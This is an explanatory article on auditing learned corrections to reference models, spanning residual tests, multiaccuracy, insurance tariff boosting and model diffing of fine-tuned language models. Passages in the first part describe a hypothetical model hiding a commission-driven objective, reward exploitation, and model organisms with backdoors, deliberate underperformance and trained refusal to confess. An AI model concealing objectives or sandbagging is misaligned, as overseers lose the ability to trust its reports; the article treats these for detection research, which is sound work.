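# Auditing the learned correction to a trusted reference model

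## What is a learned correction, and what could it reveal?

A learned correction is an adjustment that a machine-learning system makes to the answers of a model people already trust. The trusted model, or *reference model*, stays fixed. It may be a lender's scorecard (a table that turns income, debts and payment history into points), a law of physics, a computer simulation, or a language model already in use for some time. A second, more flexible model learns from data how to change the reference model's answers so that they score better. Engineers mostly do this for accuracy, but in principle the correction contains only what the second model added. An *auditor* (a person, algorithm or AI agent that looks for systematic patterns in the correction) might therefore use it to find where the reference model goes wrong, or what training added.

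### The simplest case

Write x for the facts about a case, g(x) for the reference's prediction and d(x) for the correction. Then

final prediction = g(x) + d(x).

Suppose g estimates the cost of repairing a burst pipe and returns 100 for every house. Invoices average 112 for houses built before 1940 and 100 for all others. Invoices for three of the old houses might be 105, 118 and 113, so their *residuals* (observed outcome minus the reference's prediction) are 5, 18 and 13, which average 12. A learner that minimises squared error will set d(x) = 12 for the old houses and d(x) = 0 for the rest, because the mean residual is the constant with the smallest squared error within each group.

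None of the three residuals is exactly 12, because each combines the reference's error with random noise. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) shows that if the data follow y = f(x) + ε, where f is the true function and ε is that noise, then the residual y − g(x) equals f(x) − g(x) plus ε. Its expected square is the reference's squared error plus the variance of the noise. A residual can be computed only for a single case whose outcome is known, while a correction is a function that also gives a value for houses nobody has repaired yet. With enough good data, the correction d(x) comes close to f(x) − g(x), the part of the residual worth examining.

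A learner can also make corrections somewhere other than the output. *The Tutor-Pupil Augmentation* (Biparva, Schoukens and Materassi, 2026) describes a scheme in which the learner changes the input and leaves the reference's formula alone. For example, if a cost formula uses floor area, the learner might enter a larger area for an old house. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so the correction can be expressed as a ratio. If the reference gives a word a probability of 0.02 and the adjusted model gives it 0.06, the ratio is 3 and its logarithm, the *log-ratio*, is about 1.1. A *weight difference* is found by subtracting each of the reference's parameters (the numbers set by training) from the matching parameter in the adjusted model. An *activation difference* is found by running the same text through both models and subtracting their internal signals at matching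 points.

As in the pipe example, the log-ratio is a correction added to the reference, since the adjusted model's log-probability is the reference's log-probability plus the log-ratio. *Diff Mining* (2026) does a similar subtraction on the raw scores from which the model computes its probabilities. A single training run on a language model produces a log-ratio, a weight difference and an activation difference, which are useful for different things. The weight difference records the whole change, but it can contain billions of unlabelled numbers. The log-ratio is closely tied to the model's behaviour and easy to interpret word by word, but it covers only the texts on which someone has computed it.

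### Fine-tuning and the KL penalty

Fine-tuning means further training a language model that has already learned from a very large body of text, using either a smaller set of chosen examples or a reward. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes an early recipe for the reward version. People picked the best of four candidate texts, and a separate reward model learned to predict their picks. Training then adjusted a copy of the original language model to produce text that scored highly with the reward model, while the original served as the reference.

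The recipe also includes a *KL penalty* (short for Kullback–Leibler), which grows as the copy's output probabilities move away from the reference's. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the penalty is large for raising the probability of an answer the reference rated as very unlikely, and small for slight shifts among answers that were already plausible. The penalty is included because the reward model has errors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that training on the learned reward alone can exploit those errors, so that the score rises while the answers get no better.

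The KL penalty helps an auditor interpret the learned correction. Training penalized every departure from the reference, so a large departure that remains probably increased reward enough to offset the penalty. This inference depends on the penalty, which some developers now leave out. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) lists several recent works that got better results without it. An auditor can still subtract the reference from such a model, but the difference may include a good deal of drift that did not increase reward.

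The choice of reference model also matters. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), it is most often the instruction-tuned model (one already trained to follow requests), but it can be a checkpoint from earlier in the same kind of training. A habit the model learned before the reference was saved will be in both copies, so subtraction removes it.

### Three explanations for the same +12

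In the old houses, the pipes may run behind plaster and the repairs may really cost 112. The reference would then have a *blind spot*, meaning a kind of case on which it is systematically wrong.

Suppose instead that repairs on old houses cost 100, the same as on other houses, but the one firm that works on old houses includes a 12 per cent tax in the invoices it enters. Adding 12 still lowers the measured error, even on invoices the learner never saw, because those include the tax too. This is a *spurious fix*, a correction that improves the score by exploiting a flaw in the data or the reward.

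In a third version, the estimator is a language model that its developer fine-tuned on a reward that included a commission from the firm that repairs old houses. The model now estimates 112 for those houses. When asked to explain the figure, it mentions old plumbing but not the commission. A *hidden objective* is a goal or habit like this one, which training instilled and the model does not disclose.

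The correction is +12 under all three explanations, so the auditor needs other evidence to tell them apart. If a fresh batch of invoices, net of tax, averages 112, the blind spot is real. If it averages 100, the reference was right, and the auditor has to check the bookkeeping and the training reward to learn which of the other two explanations holds. The causes can also mix. Seven units of extra cost and five of misrecorded tax also add up to 12, and a report that the model found a 12-unit blind spot would then overstate it by five units.

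### What the training aimed at, and why people trusted the reference

The training target determines which explanation to suspect first. A correction trained on observed outcomes measures the reference's errors together with errors in the data, while one trained on a reward or a chosen dataset measures what that reward or dataset favours. If the people who rank answers tend to prefer long ones, the fine-tuned model will write longer answers, and its log-ratios will favour words that keep an answer going. This is not evidence that the reference's short answers were wrong. There is no residual in this case, because nobody observed a correct length from which to subtract the reference's.

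When the reward is based on checking an answer against a known result, as with a mathematics problem that has one right answer, the correction carries some information about the reference's mistakes. That information is indirect, because the reward depends only on whether the final answer was right and doesn't identify the step the reference used to get wrong.

People trust a scorecard or a gas law because they can read it. Biparva and colleagues observe that every parameter of a shallow decision tree has a complete interpretation in terms of where the tree draws its boundaries. The ideal gas law, P = nRT/V, gives pressure from temperature, volume and the amount of gas. Physicists have written down its assumptions, which are that the particles have no size and exert no force on one another except when they collide. If a correction shows that the law predicts too little pressure at small volumes,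 an auditor can ask which of these assumptions has failed.

A base language model comes with no such list. People trust it because they have used and tested it, but that doesn't tell them how it works. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attempts to work out the internal mechanisms of neural networks, starts from the position that researchers do not understand how these networks work and cannot reliably control what they do. A difference from a base model is therefore a difference from something researchers do not understand.

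*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) compared the middle layer of Anthropic's fine-tuned Claude 3 Sonnet with the same layer of its base model. The method broke the internal signals of both models into a million *features*, recurring patterns that ideally each stand for one concept. Between four and five thousand features were specific to each model, and the researchers could not readily interpret most of them. A few thousand of the shared features pointed in quite different directions in the two models. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning had put an old concept to a new use in these cases. Describing the new use would require knowing how the base model used the concept.

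There is still a decent case for reading the difference. The same note cites several results in which fine-tuned models kept using much of the base model's machinery, and on that basis expresses the hope that fine-tuning makes a small set of changes and leaves the rest mostly unchanged. Finding and reading those changes should be easier than reading the whole model. However, the difference does not show faults that the base model already had and that fine-tuning left alone.

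In most published work, corrections to readable references are trained on outcomes and corrections to familiar ones on rewards, but either kind of reference can be used with either kind of training signal. A bank could train a correction to its scorecard on profit instead of repayment, and a developer could fine-tune a language model on recorded outcomes.

### From residuals to model diffing

Statisticians were studying residuals long before anyone had a neural network to correct. John Tukey defined a residual as data minus fit. *John W. Tukey and Data Analysis* (Hoaglin, 2003) describes a technique he published in 1949 for tables in which each entry should equal a row effect plus a column effect. Tukey isolated the component of the residuals proportional to the product of the two effects. A large value could mean that a few observations were discrepant, or that the data were on the wrong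 scale for an additive model. The question of whether a pattern in the errors comes from the model or the data therefore dates back at least to 1949. In 1963 Anscombe and Tukey collected graphical and numerical methods for examining residuals to judge whether the original analysis had been appropriate.

In Tukey's "twicing", an analyst smooths a series of data, smooths the residuals in the same way, and adds the second result to the first. Boosting, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire introduced as a way to combine many weak predictors into a strong one, is closely related. *Boosting for high-dimensional linear models* describes the squared-error version of boosting as repeated least-squares fitting of residuals and identifies a single step of it with twicing. *Recursive Bias Estimation and L₂ Boosting* (2008) shows that with some smoothers this procedure overestimates the bias it is meant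 to remove, so the corrections get worse with each round unless the analyst stops in time.

Users of scientific simulations also began estimating corrections, but for a different reason. They can tune a simulation's settings to match observations, but a simplified model may fit badly even at its best settings. In *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, Kennedy and O'Hagan tuned the settings and also estimated a correction for the remaining mismatch, which later writers call *model discrepancy*. Their main example used data from a nuclear radiation release at Tomsk in Russia.

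*Model diffing* is the study of a model through its differences from a related one. The name is an analogy to software, where programmers review the lines that changed since the last version instead of rereading the whole program. Lindsey and colleagues trace the idea to OpenAI's Clarity team in 2018. The following year, in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Evan Hubinger described it as a systematic comparison of models at the level of concepts, which could let an overseer follow how a model changes during training. Many researchers now use the term more narrowly, for the internal changes that fine-tuning makes. One recent method has the form g(x) + d(x). As Barez and colleagues describe it, researchers keep a block of the base network unchanged and train an added correction term until the sum reproduces what the fine-tuned block does.

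### Model organisms

To test whether a method finds real errors, a statistician can choose a function, generate noisy data from it and compare what the method recovers with the original function. Agrawal and colleagues did this with a polynomial before they turned to data on human decisions. Methods for finding hidden objectives need a similar test, but nobody knows the correct answer for an ordinary commercial model. Researchers therefore build *model organisms*, which are models deliberately trained to have a known behaviour, and check whether the methods find it.

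*Model organisms of misalignment*, a 2023 proposal from researchers at Anthropic, argued for building such models to learn how dangerous behaviour arises and to test countermeasures. It also ranked demonstrations by realism. The least realistic prove only that a behaviour is possible. In the most realistic, the behaviour appears even though the developers were trying to avoid it, which is evidence of how likely it is. Later organisms have included models with backdoors (triggers in the prompt that switch on bad behaviour) and models that deliberately do badly on tests of their abilities. *AuditBench* (2026) adds the requirement that an organism should not confess when asked, because a model that confesses is easy to catch and a poor stand-in for one that conceals something.

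Planting a behaviour in a model organism can damage the model, and the damage can bias a test in either direction. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 80 published models, each with a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. On a test of ordinary conversation, the models reached about 86 per cent of the base model's score. On a measure of how far their written reasoning could pass for the base model's, they reached only 47 per cent. Retraining on the same rules with a gentler method recovered much of the loss. In a second set of organisms, the planted quirk was easier to find by a simple reading of activations in the models that had stayed closer to the base model, so crude training had made it harder to find. But some of the models that had learned their quirk from synthetic documents carried traces of it in their activation differences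 even on unrelated text, which makes them easier to audit than a model that nobody had tampered with.

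## How can a pattern in the errors be told from noise?

The three old houses in the pipe example had residuals of 5, 18 and 13, which average 12. If the reference were right about old houses and the noise followed a bell curve, three residuals would average this far from zero, relative to their spread, about 9 per cent of the time, so this is weak evidence of a blind spot even if the auditor chose old houses in advance. If the auditor checked a hundred kinds of house and reported the worst, it is hardly evidence, because about nine of them would look this bad by luck alone.

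A flexible learner searches far more than a hundred kinds of case, so it will nearly always find some pattern in the errors. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) point out in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* that, in the extreme case, any imperfect classifier does badly on the group of everyone it misclassified. Nobody could have named that group beforehand. An auditor therefore needs to know how much of a pattern the same search would have found in pure noise.

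### Predicting the residuals

In a *residual prediction test*, the analyst fits the reference model to data and trains a flexible learner to predict the residuals from the facts about each case. The analyst then checks whether the learner predicts them better than it would if the reference were correct. This comparison is the hard part because a flexible learner fits even random numbers to some extent.

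Shah and Bühlmann (2017), in *Goodness of fit tests for high-dimensional linear models*, solved this for linear models, whose prediction is a weighted sum of the inputs. Suppose the analyst chooses the weights by ordinary least squares, which minimises the sum of squared errors. If the linear model is correct, the residuals depend only on the inputs and the noise, and dividing them by their overall length removes the unknown size of the noise. The analyst can therefore simulate residuals without knowing the true weights, by drawing random numbers from a bell curve, fitting the same linear model to them, and rescaling the residuals. The analyst then trains the learner on each simulated set exactly as on the real one. If the learner fits 4 of 999 simulated sets at least as well as the real residuals, the p-value is (1 + 4)/(1 + 999), or 0.005.

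The worked example uses 442 diabetes patients, with ten measurements each and a score for how far the disease had progressed a year later. It tests whether squares and products of the measurements help to predict the score. The learner is the Lasso, a form of regression whose penalty sets many weights to exactly zero. With the penalty switched off, the procedure is the textbook F-test, and the p-value was roughly 10 per cent. At one moderate setting of the penalty, however, the learner fitted the real residuals far better than it fitted any of the fake ones.

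Reporting only the best setting would be the same mistake as reporting only the worst kind of house, so Shah and Bühlmann ran all 100 settings on every data set, real and fake. For each data set, they recorded the largest number of standard deviations, across all the settings, by which its error fell below the errors of the other data sets. The comparison is fair because the fake sets went through the same search. The p-value was below 1 per cent, and it stayed there when they built the fake noise by resampling the real residuals instead of assuming a bell curve.

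If there are more inputs than cases, a weighted sum can usually match any outcomes, so the linear model cannot be wrong without a further assumption. Shah and Bühlmann assume that only a few inputs matter, and fit the reference with the Lasso. The Lasso residuals depend a little on the true weights, so they have to compute the fake residuals from outcomes simulated with the fitted model. Their proof that this works requires fairly strong conditions, but in their simulations the false-alarm rate stayed under control in a wider range of conditions.

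### Why the data must be split, and the direction cleaned

Many scorecards are logistic regressions, which turn a weighted sum into a probability. *Goodness-of-fit testing in high-dimensional generalized linear models* (Janková, Shah and colleagues, 2019) extended the test to these and other models that pass a weighted sum through a fixed curve. The extended test first divides each residual by the standard deviation the model implies. For a predicted repayment probability of 0.9, this standard deviation is √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3. A borrower who repays has a scaled residual of 0.1/0.3, about 0.33, and one who defaults has −0.9/0.3 = −3.

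The trick with fake residuals has no counterpart here, so Janková and colleagues divide the data in two. On one half they fit the reference and train a learner, such as a random forest (an average of many decision trees), to predict its residuals. On the other half they fit the reference again and compute a second set of residuals, R₁ to Rₙ. The forest predicts these without having seen them. Its predictions, after a cleaning step and rescaled so that their squares sum to one, become weights w₁ to wₙ, and the test statistic is

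T = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + wₙRₙ.

Without the split, the forest would have partly fitted the noise in the residuals it was predicting, and T would be large even if the reference were correct. On fresh cases, the noise is unrelated to the forest's predictions, so the products tend to cancel.

The cleaning step, called *debiasing*, limits how much errors in the reference's estimated weights affect T. The analyst's estimates are never exact, and the Lasso shrinks them towards zero, so the residuals keep faint traces of the inputs even when the logistic form is right. If the forest's predictions rise and fall with the same inputs, these traces add up over hundreds of cases and push T away from zero. Janková and colleagues regress the forest's predictions on the inputs and keep only the part the regression leaves unexplained. That part is almost uncorrelated with every input, so the traces nearly cancel.

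Debiasing also removes most failings that a simple change of weights would fix, so the test mainly detects missing curves and interactions. An auditor checking a scorecard whose weights were fixed years ago would want to catch the other failings too, and can skip debiasing because nobody estimated any weights from the test data.

If the reference is correct and the number of inputs that matter is small enough relative to the sample size, T approximately follows the standard bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A value above 1.64 occurs about 5 per cent of the time, and a value above 3 about once in 740 trials. This holds whichever learner supplied the weights, so the auditor can use a forest, boosted trees or any other learner without deriving a new distribution for T. If the reference is wrong, the centre of the curve shifts by an amount that depends on how well the weights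 align with the signal missing from the reference, and it does not shift if the learner's predictions are unrelated to that signal. A large T shows only that the data contain a pattern, which could come from flawed labels, like the tax in the invoices.

In simulations with 800 cases and 500 inputs, of which five mattered, the test wrongly rejected a correct logistic model in 2 to 6 per cent of runs, close to the intended 5. In one setting with a missing nonlinear term, it detected the problem in 14 per cent of runs when the term was weak and in 96 per cent when the term was twice as strong. A benchmark version given the five inputs that mattered detected it in 70 and 100 per cent of runs, respectively. The loss of power was small for the strong term but large for the weak one, though Janková and colleagues call it relatively small.

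An older check, the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, sorts cases into bands by predicted probability and compares predicted with actual rates in each band. Janková and colleagues explain that it has little power when very different cases share the same prediction. Suppose a scorecard predicts a repayment rate of 0.8 for equal numbers of students and pensioners, whose true rates are 0.9 and 0.7. The band as a whole repays at 0.8, so the comparison shows no error. A learner given student status as an input would find the pattern in the residuals.

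### Testing a reference without a formula

Both tests require the reference to be a transformation of a weighted sum. Liu, Yang and Xu (2026) drop that requirement in *SPARK*, so the reference can be a neural network or another black box. They train the reference on one part of the data and compute residuals on the rest. Since no learner trained on finite data is exactly right, they test the hypothesis that the reference's errors shrink at a specified rate as the training data grow.

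A single set of weights can miss a failing. SPARK addresses this by taking every pair of test cases, multiplying their two residuals together, and multiplying the result by a measure of how alike the cases are, adjusted for average similarity. The statistic is the average of these products over all pairs. It is large if similar cases tend to have errors in the same direction, whatever shape the pattern has. To see how large it would be by chance, the analyst flips the sign of each residual at random and recomputes the statistic, repeating this several hundred times. The flips preserve the size of every error but remove any tendency for similar cases to have errors in the same direction.

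Liu and colleagues applied this test to quality ratings of 4,898 white wines. When they used three quarters of the data for training, the test found leftover structure in two linear methods and a small neural network, with p-values that rounded to zero. The median p-values for support vector regression and boosted trees were 0.22 and 0.25, although they varied a good deal between random splits. A random forest had the lowest prediction error of the six methods, but its median p-value was still 0.04. Liu and colleagues suggest that a forest, which averages over nearby cases, predicts well where the data contain many similar wines and is biased where they contain few.

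In *Multicalibration Boosting*, Ye and Li (2026) also found that, in simulated data, a random forest often had lower overall error than a linear model but larger average errors within particular groups. Low overall error is therefore not evidence that the remaining errors have no pattern.

### From a p-value to a tolerance

SPARK tests for all patterns at once, but it gives the auditor only a p-value, without describing the cases that produce the pattern. The p-value also doesn't measure how important an error is. With ten million cases, an error too small to affect any decision can be highly statistically significant.

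Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, set a tolerance instead. Let outcomes and predictions lie between 0 and 1, and write g(x) for the reference's prediction as before. An auditor is a learning algorithm that looks for a function h(x), with values between −1 and 1, that tracks the reference's errors. It has found a failing if

the mean of h(x)(g(x) − y) exceeds a,

where a is the tolerance. The bracket is the residual with its sign reversed, so h should be positive where the reference predicts too high. A predictor is *multiaccurate* for a class of functions if no h in the class exceeds the tolerance.

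The quantity is similar to T, since both multiply a predicted error by an actual one. The auditor still needs enough fresh cases to estimate it. Each product lies between −1 and 1, so with 50 cases the standard error can be as large as 0.14, which exceeds a tolerance of 0.1. With 10,000 cases it is at most 0.01.

Once the auditor has found such an h, subtracting a small multiple of it is guaranteed to help. Replace g(x) with g(x) − a·h(x) and expand the square:

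(g − ah − y)² = (g − y)² − 2a·h(g − y) + a²h².

After averaging, the middle term lowers the mean squared error by more than 2a × a = 2a², because the mean of h(g − y) exceeds a. The last term raises it by at most a², because h² is never more than 1. Each success therefore lowers the error by at least a². The error cannot start above 1 or end below 0, so the auditor can succeed at most 1/a² times. With a = 0.1, there are at most 100 rounds.

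Suppose a scorecard predicts a repayment probability of 0.9 for half of its applicants, but their actual repayment rate is 0.6, and its predictions for the other half are correct. Let h be 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. The mean product of h and the error (prediction minus outcome) is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, which exceeds 0.1. Subtracting 0.1·h from the predictions reduces the gap from 0.3 to 0.2, and the mean squared error falls by 0.5 × (0.09 − 0.04) = 0.025.

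Kim and colleagues' own algorithm, Multiaccuracy Boost, multiplies the predictions by a factor instead of subtracting from them, and it reduces a different measure of error (cross-entropy). Like boosting on residuals, it trains a new h on the error the last round left. Their bound on the number of rounds also grows as 1/a².

The tolerance a applies to the size of the error times the share of cases affected. An error of 0.5 for one applicant in twenty contributes only 0.025, so an audit with a = 0.1 would not flag it. Lowering a to 0.025 raises the limit from 100 rounds to 1,600. If the auditor uses a fresh batch of cases in every round, as the theory assumes, the total data required grows roughly as 1/a⁴, or 256-fold in this example.

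A stricter standard, *multicalibration*, applies the same check separately at each level of the prediction. A scorecard might overrate the self-employed applicants it scores highly and underrate those it scores poorly. If these errors cancel out across all self-employed applicants, an auditor that looks only at group membership will miss them. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026), in *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration*, show that a more expressive learner gets a stronger guarantee. If the learner can add any function from the audit class to the current prediction, the result is multiaccurate. If it can also limit the change to a chosen range of predictions, the result is multicalibrated after a final rounding.

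Globus-Harris and Livni Navon also ask whether the repair is worth the data it uses. They cite benchmark experiments by Hansen and colleagues in which training on all the data, with an ordinary calibration method, sometimes gave better multicalibration than holding some back for a separate correction. This is an objection to using the correction to improve a model, but an auditor who wants to know where an existing model fails has to hold back data anyway.

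### Turning the auditor into a description

Since h is a smoothed version of the errors, a person can look at the cases where it is large. Kim and colleagues tried this on a neural network that classified photographs of faces as male or female. They had trained it on more than 200,000 pictures of celebrities, and it was 98.4 per cent accurate on other pictures of that kind. They then audited it on two other collections, LFW+a and PPB. LFW+a had a similar mix of people. PPB was balanced by sex and skin colour, and provided only 855 faces for the audit and 415 for the final test.

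The auditor was a simple linear method (ridge regression) working on a compressed description of each picture. It received no labels for race or skin colour. Multiaccuracy Boost stopped after seven rounds on the first collection and five on the second, with these results:

| Test photographs | Group | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFW+a | everyone | 5.4% | 4.1% |
| LFW+a | women | 23.1% | 11.3% |
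| LFW+a | men | 0.7% | 3.2% |
| PPB | everyone | 9.9% | 3.9% |
| PPB | darker-skinned women | 39.8% | 12.5% |
| PPB | lighter-skinned women | 5.2% | 1.0% |
| PPB | darker-skinned men | 1.0% | 2.9% |
| PPB | lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% |

The correction helped the groups with the worst errors but made the classifier worse on men. Kim and colleagues prove a "do no harm" bound for groups the auditor can pick out, but the bound allows a group's error to triple and then rise by a further margin.

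They ranked the PPB test photographs by the absolute size of h to describe the classifier's failing in words. In the first round, the three highest-ranked photographs were all of women, both black and white, and the lowest-ranked were all of men in suits. After one round of correction they trained a second h, and its highest-ranked photographs were all of darker-skinned women. A developer would conclude that the classifier fails on women, and that after the first correction the main remaining trouble is with darker-skinned women.

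This summary depends on someone looking at a few pictures and naming what they have in common. The labels in the collection confirm it for darker-skinned women, since the original error rate for that group was 39.8 per cent. The explanation for the suits is more doubtful. Kim and colleagues suggest that the classifier treats a suit as strong evidence of a man. This is plausible, but a low value of h means only that the auditor found little error in those pictures. Photographs of women in suits would be a better test.

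### What a null result means

If no h exceeds the tolerance, the auditor has learned only that this learning algorithm, with these inputs and this much data, found no failing of that size. Ye and Li show how much this result depends on the algorithm and the inputs. They simulated outcomes from five continuous inputs and two yes/no inputs labelled gender and ethnicity. They tried three auditing algorithms on a linear reference model and a random forest. One could only add a constant within a band of predictions, one fitted a linear function, and one fitted a decision tree.

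When the auditors had access to gender and ethnicity but the procedure did not split the data by group, constant corrections barely reduced the average error within groups, while linear functions and trees reduced it greatly. Splitting the data into the four groups made even constants useful. On groups with curved boundaries in the continuous inputs, only the trees reduced the error much. When Ye and Li withheld gender and ethnicity, none of the auditors noticeably reduced the group errors, because even the trees could not use the remaining inputs to tell the groups apart.

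The face auditor succeeded without labels because skin colour is visible in a photograph and the compressed description preserved it. When Kim and colleagues instead used internal signals from the classifier's second-to-last layer, the error on darker-skinned women fell only to 17.0 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent using the compressed description. They suggest that the classifier's layers may carry less information about such traits because training kept what was useful for its own task. An auditor that relies only on the reference's internal signals may therefore miss some of what the reference misses.

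Repeated rounds widen the search. Ye and Li prove that, in the limit, the procedure removes every failing that a sum of the auditor's functions can express, which means that many shallow trees together can cover patterns that no single tree could. With a fixed list of groups, repetition adds only combinations of those groups. Stopping early also weakens the guarantee. If the learner is guaranteed to find only half of the strongest available pattern, their bound allows failings up to four times the stopping threshold. A powerful auditor eventually fits noise if it runs for too long, so they used cross-validation to decide when to stop.

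Even an auditor with the right inputs and unlimited data may not finish the search for a pattern. Kearns and colleagues describe a classifier that accepts every black man and every white woman and rejects everyone else. In a population evenly divided by race and sex, it accepts half of each race and half of each sex. Auditing race or sex alone would therefore reveal no disparity, even though the classifier rejects every black woman. With d yes/no attributes, there are at least 2ᵈ combinations of attributes to check. A moderately large sample is enough to estimate the rates for all of them, but checking them one by one soon takes too long as d grows.

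They prove that, under assumptions that were standard in complexity theory, no algorithm can find unequally treated groups in a reasonable time for every population, even when the groups are simple combinations of attributes. This is because finding such a group amounts to finding a rule that predicts the classifier's decisions better than chance, a problem known as *weak agnostic learning*. Suppose a classifier accepts half of all applicants, but 80 per cent of a group that makes up a fifth of them. Predicting "accept" for members of the group and "reject" for everyone else is then right 62 per cent of the time. The theorem concerns acceptance rates and false positives, but Globus-Harris and Livni Navon note that multicalibration is linked to weak agnostic learning in the same way.

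This result concerns the worst case. The equivalence holds for each population separately, so if an ordinary learning method can find such a rule in a particular data set, it can also audit that data set. Kearns and colleagues used simple regressions to search for mistreated groups in a real data set on communities and crime, with 18 protected attributes, and found the approach effective. When such a search finds a group, anyone can check the finding by computing one average on fresh cases, but there is no comparably simple way to check a search that found nothing.

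## How do lenders and insurers read a correction to a scorecard?

When a bank declines an applicant because of a credit score, it needs to explain which parts of the credit record counted against them. A conventional scorecard makes this easy because each characteristic has its own points, as *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out. Insurers must also be able to justify differences in premiums, according to *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* (Krúpová, Rachdi and Guibert, 2025). Boosted decision trees often predict defaults and claims better than a scorecard, but they have no table of points. A lender or insurer that uses them as a correction therefore has to find out which factors the correction acts on, and for which customers, as well as test for patterns in the errors.

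### Boosting with the tariff as an offset

An insurer's tariff is usually a *generalized linear model* (GLM). For claim counts, it adds up a contribution from each rating factor, such as the driver's age or the region, and takes the exponential of the sum, so each factor multiplies the prediction. To train a correction, the insurer freezes the tariff and enters the logarithm of its prediction as an *offset*, a term with a fixed weight of one. Boosted trees then learn only what to add:

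log(final prediction) = log(tariff's prediction) + correction.

Suppose the tariff predicts 0.10 claims a year for a policy. The logarithm of 0.10 is −2.30. A correction of 0.47 raises it to −1.83, and taking the exponential gives 0.16 claims a year. Adding 0.47 on the log scale therefore multiplies the predicted claim rate by 1.6.

Boosting builds the correction in small steps, one tree at a time. Each tree sorts policies into groups. Suppose the tariff predicts 100 claims in total for one group, and the insurer records 160. Under the Poisson deviance, the usual error measure for counts, the best single addition for that group is log(160/100), or 0.47. Boosting adds a fraction of that, perhaps a tenth, so the first tree adds 0.047 and raises the predicted total to about 105. The next tree is fitted to the remaining gap of 55. Training stops when predictions for held-out policies no longer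 improve, which may be before the correction reaches 0.47.

A neural network can replace the trees. Havrylenko and Heger (2022), in *Detection of Interacting Variables for Generalized Linear Models via Neural Networks*, set the network's final weights to zero so that training starts from exactly the tariff's predictions. Their method needs only these predictions, not the tariff's formula, so an outside auditor could apply it to a tariff whose formula is secret.

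An offset also keeps needless changes out of the correction. Côté and Côté (2026), in *Quantifying structural stability of transparent models for general insurance pricing*, retrained boosted models on three public car-insurance datasets, either from scratch or with the old model's predictions as an offset. The offset reduced the average relative change in individual predictions by 30 to 88 per cent and usually changed the error by less than 1 per cent. Much of the difference between an old model and an independently trained new one therefore does not improve accuracy. An auditor who subtracted a tariff from a separately trained model would have to examine those changes too.

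### Finding the next interaction to add

Actuaries check a correction with a *double lift plot*. They sort policies by the ratio of the corrected prediction to the tariff's prediction, divide them into bins, and compare both predictions with the claims in each bin. If the correction raised the prediction for some policies from about 0.10 to 0.16 claims a year, and those policies averaged 0.16, it was right about them. Havrylenko and Heger made this comparison on held-out data from a set of 678,013 French policies. The average gap between predicted and observed claim frequency was 0.033 for the tariff and 0.007 for the corrected model.

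The plot shows where the tariff fails without naming the missing term. That term is often an *interaction*, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on another. With 40 factors there are 780 possible pairs, too many to examine by hand, so Havrylenko and Heger rank the pairs by how strongly the trained network combines them. Each unit in the network's first layer takes a weighted sum of the inputs. For inputs a and b,

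strength(a, b) = sum over units j of influence_j × min(|w_ja|, |w_jb|),

where w_ja is the weight that unit j gives to input a, and influence_j is calculated from the sizes of the weights between that unit and the output. The formula uses the smaller weight because a unit that ignores one of two inputs cannot combine them. The actuary then adds each of the top-ranked pairs to the frozen tariff, one at a time, as an ordinary readable term, and keeps the one that improves the fit most.

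They tested this on 2 million artificial policies, using a tariff that omitted two interactions, x₄x₅ and x₅²x₆. The ranking put the two correct pairs first and second. The third pair, x₄ and x₆, scored almost as high as the second, although x₄ and x₆ don't interact. Both interact with x₅, and the score apparently picks up this indirect link. After they added x₄x₅ to the tariff, a new search ranked x₅ and x₆ first, but adding the plain product x₅x₆ left the test deviance unchanged at 0.3134. Only the squared form, x₅²x₆, reduced it, to 0.3104, so an actuary who stopped at the plain product could have discarded a correct finding.

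The methods disagreed on the French data, where the right answer is unknown. The network's strongest pair was the car's age and the bonus-malus level, a rating based on past claims. Boosted trees with the tariff as an offset, read with a different measure of interaction, ranked the car's age and fuel type first and the network's top pair fifth. Havrylenko and Heger then added the network's top ten pairs to the tariff one at a time. AIC, a common criterion for comparing models, favoured bonus-malus and region, while BIC, which penalises extra coefficients more heavily, favoured the car's age and fuel. All ten additions gave the same deviance on the test data to four decimal places, so that data could not separate them. The car's age and fuel type has the best support, since it came first or second in both rankings.

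### Rewriting the correction as coefficients

The *Interpretable Boosted Linear Model* keeps the whole correction and expresses it in the tariff's own terms. Gawłowski and Wang (2025), in *Interpretable Boosted GLM*, trained boosted trees on the errors of a GLM for the same French data. They then divided each policy's correction among the rating factors with *SHAP*, an attribution method from game theory. In principle, SHAP introduces the factors one at a time, records how much each changes the prediction, and averages over every possible order. The contributions, plus a constant, add up exactly to the correction on the log scale. Dividing a factor's contribution φⱼ by the factor's value xⱼ turns it into an adjustment to the tariff's coefficient βⱼ:

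adjusted coefficient = βⱼ + φⱼ(x)/xⱼ.

So each policy gets its own version of the tariff. The division fails if xⱼ is zero, and a baseline category in the tariff has no coefficient to adjust. In both cases, the program adds the contribution to the intercept instead, according to the software guide from IFoA-ADSWP, a British actuarial working party.

One example is a 61-year-old driver with a two-year-old car. The tariff predicts 0.294 claims, and the correction multiplies this by 0.378 to give 0.111. The correction changes the coefficient for the car's age from −0.060 to −0.354. For a two-year-old car, that change contributes −0.59 of the total correction of −0.97 on the log scale. Most of the rest comes from the car's brand, its fuel and the driver's age.

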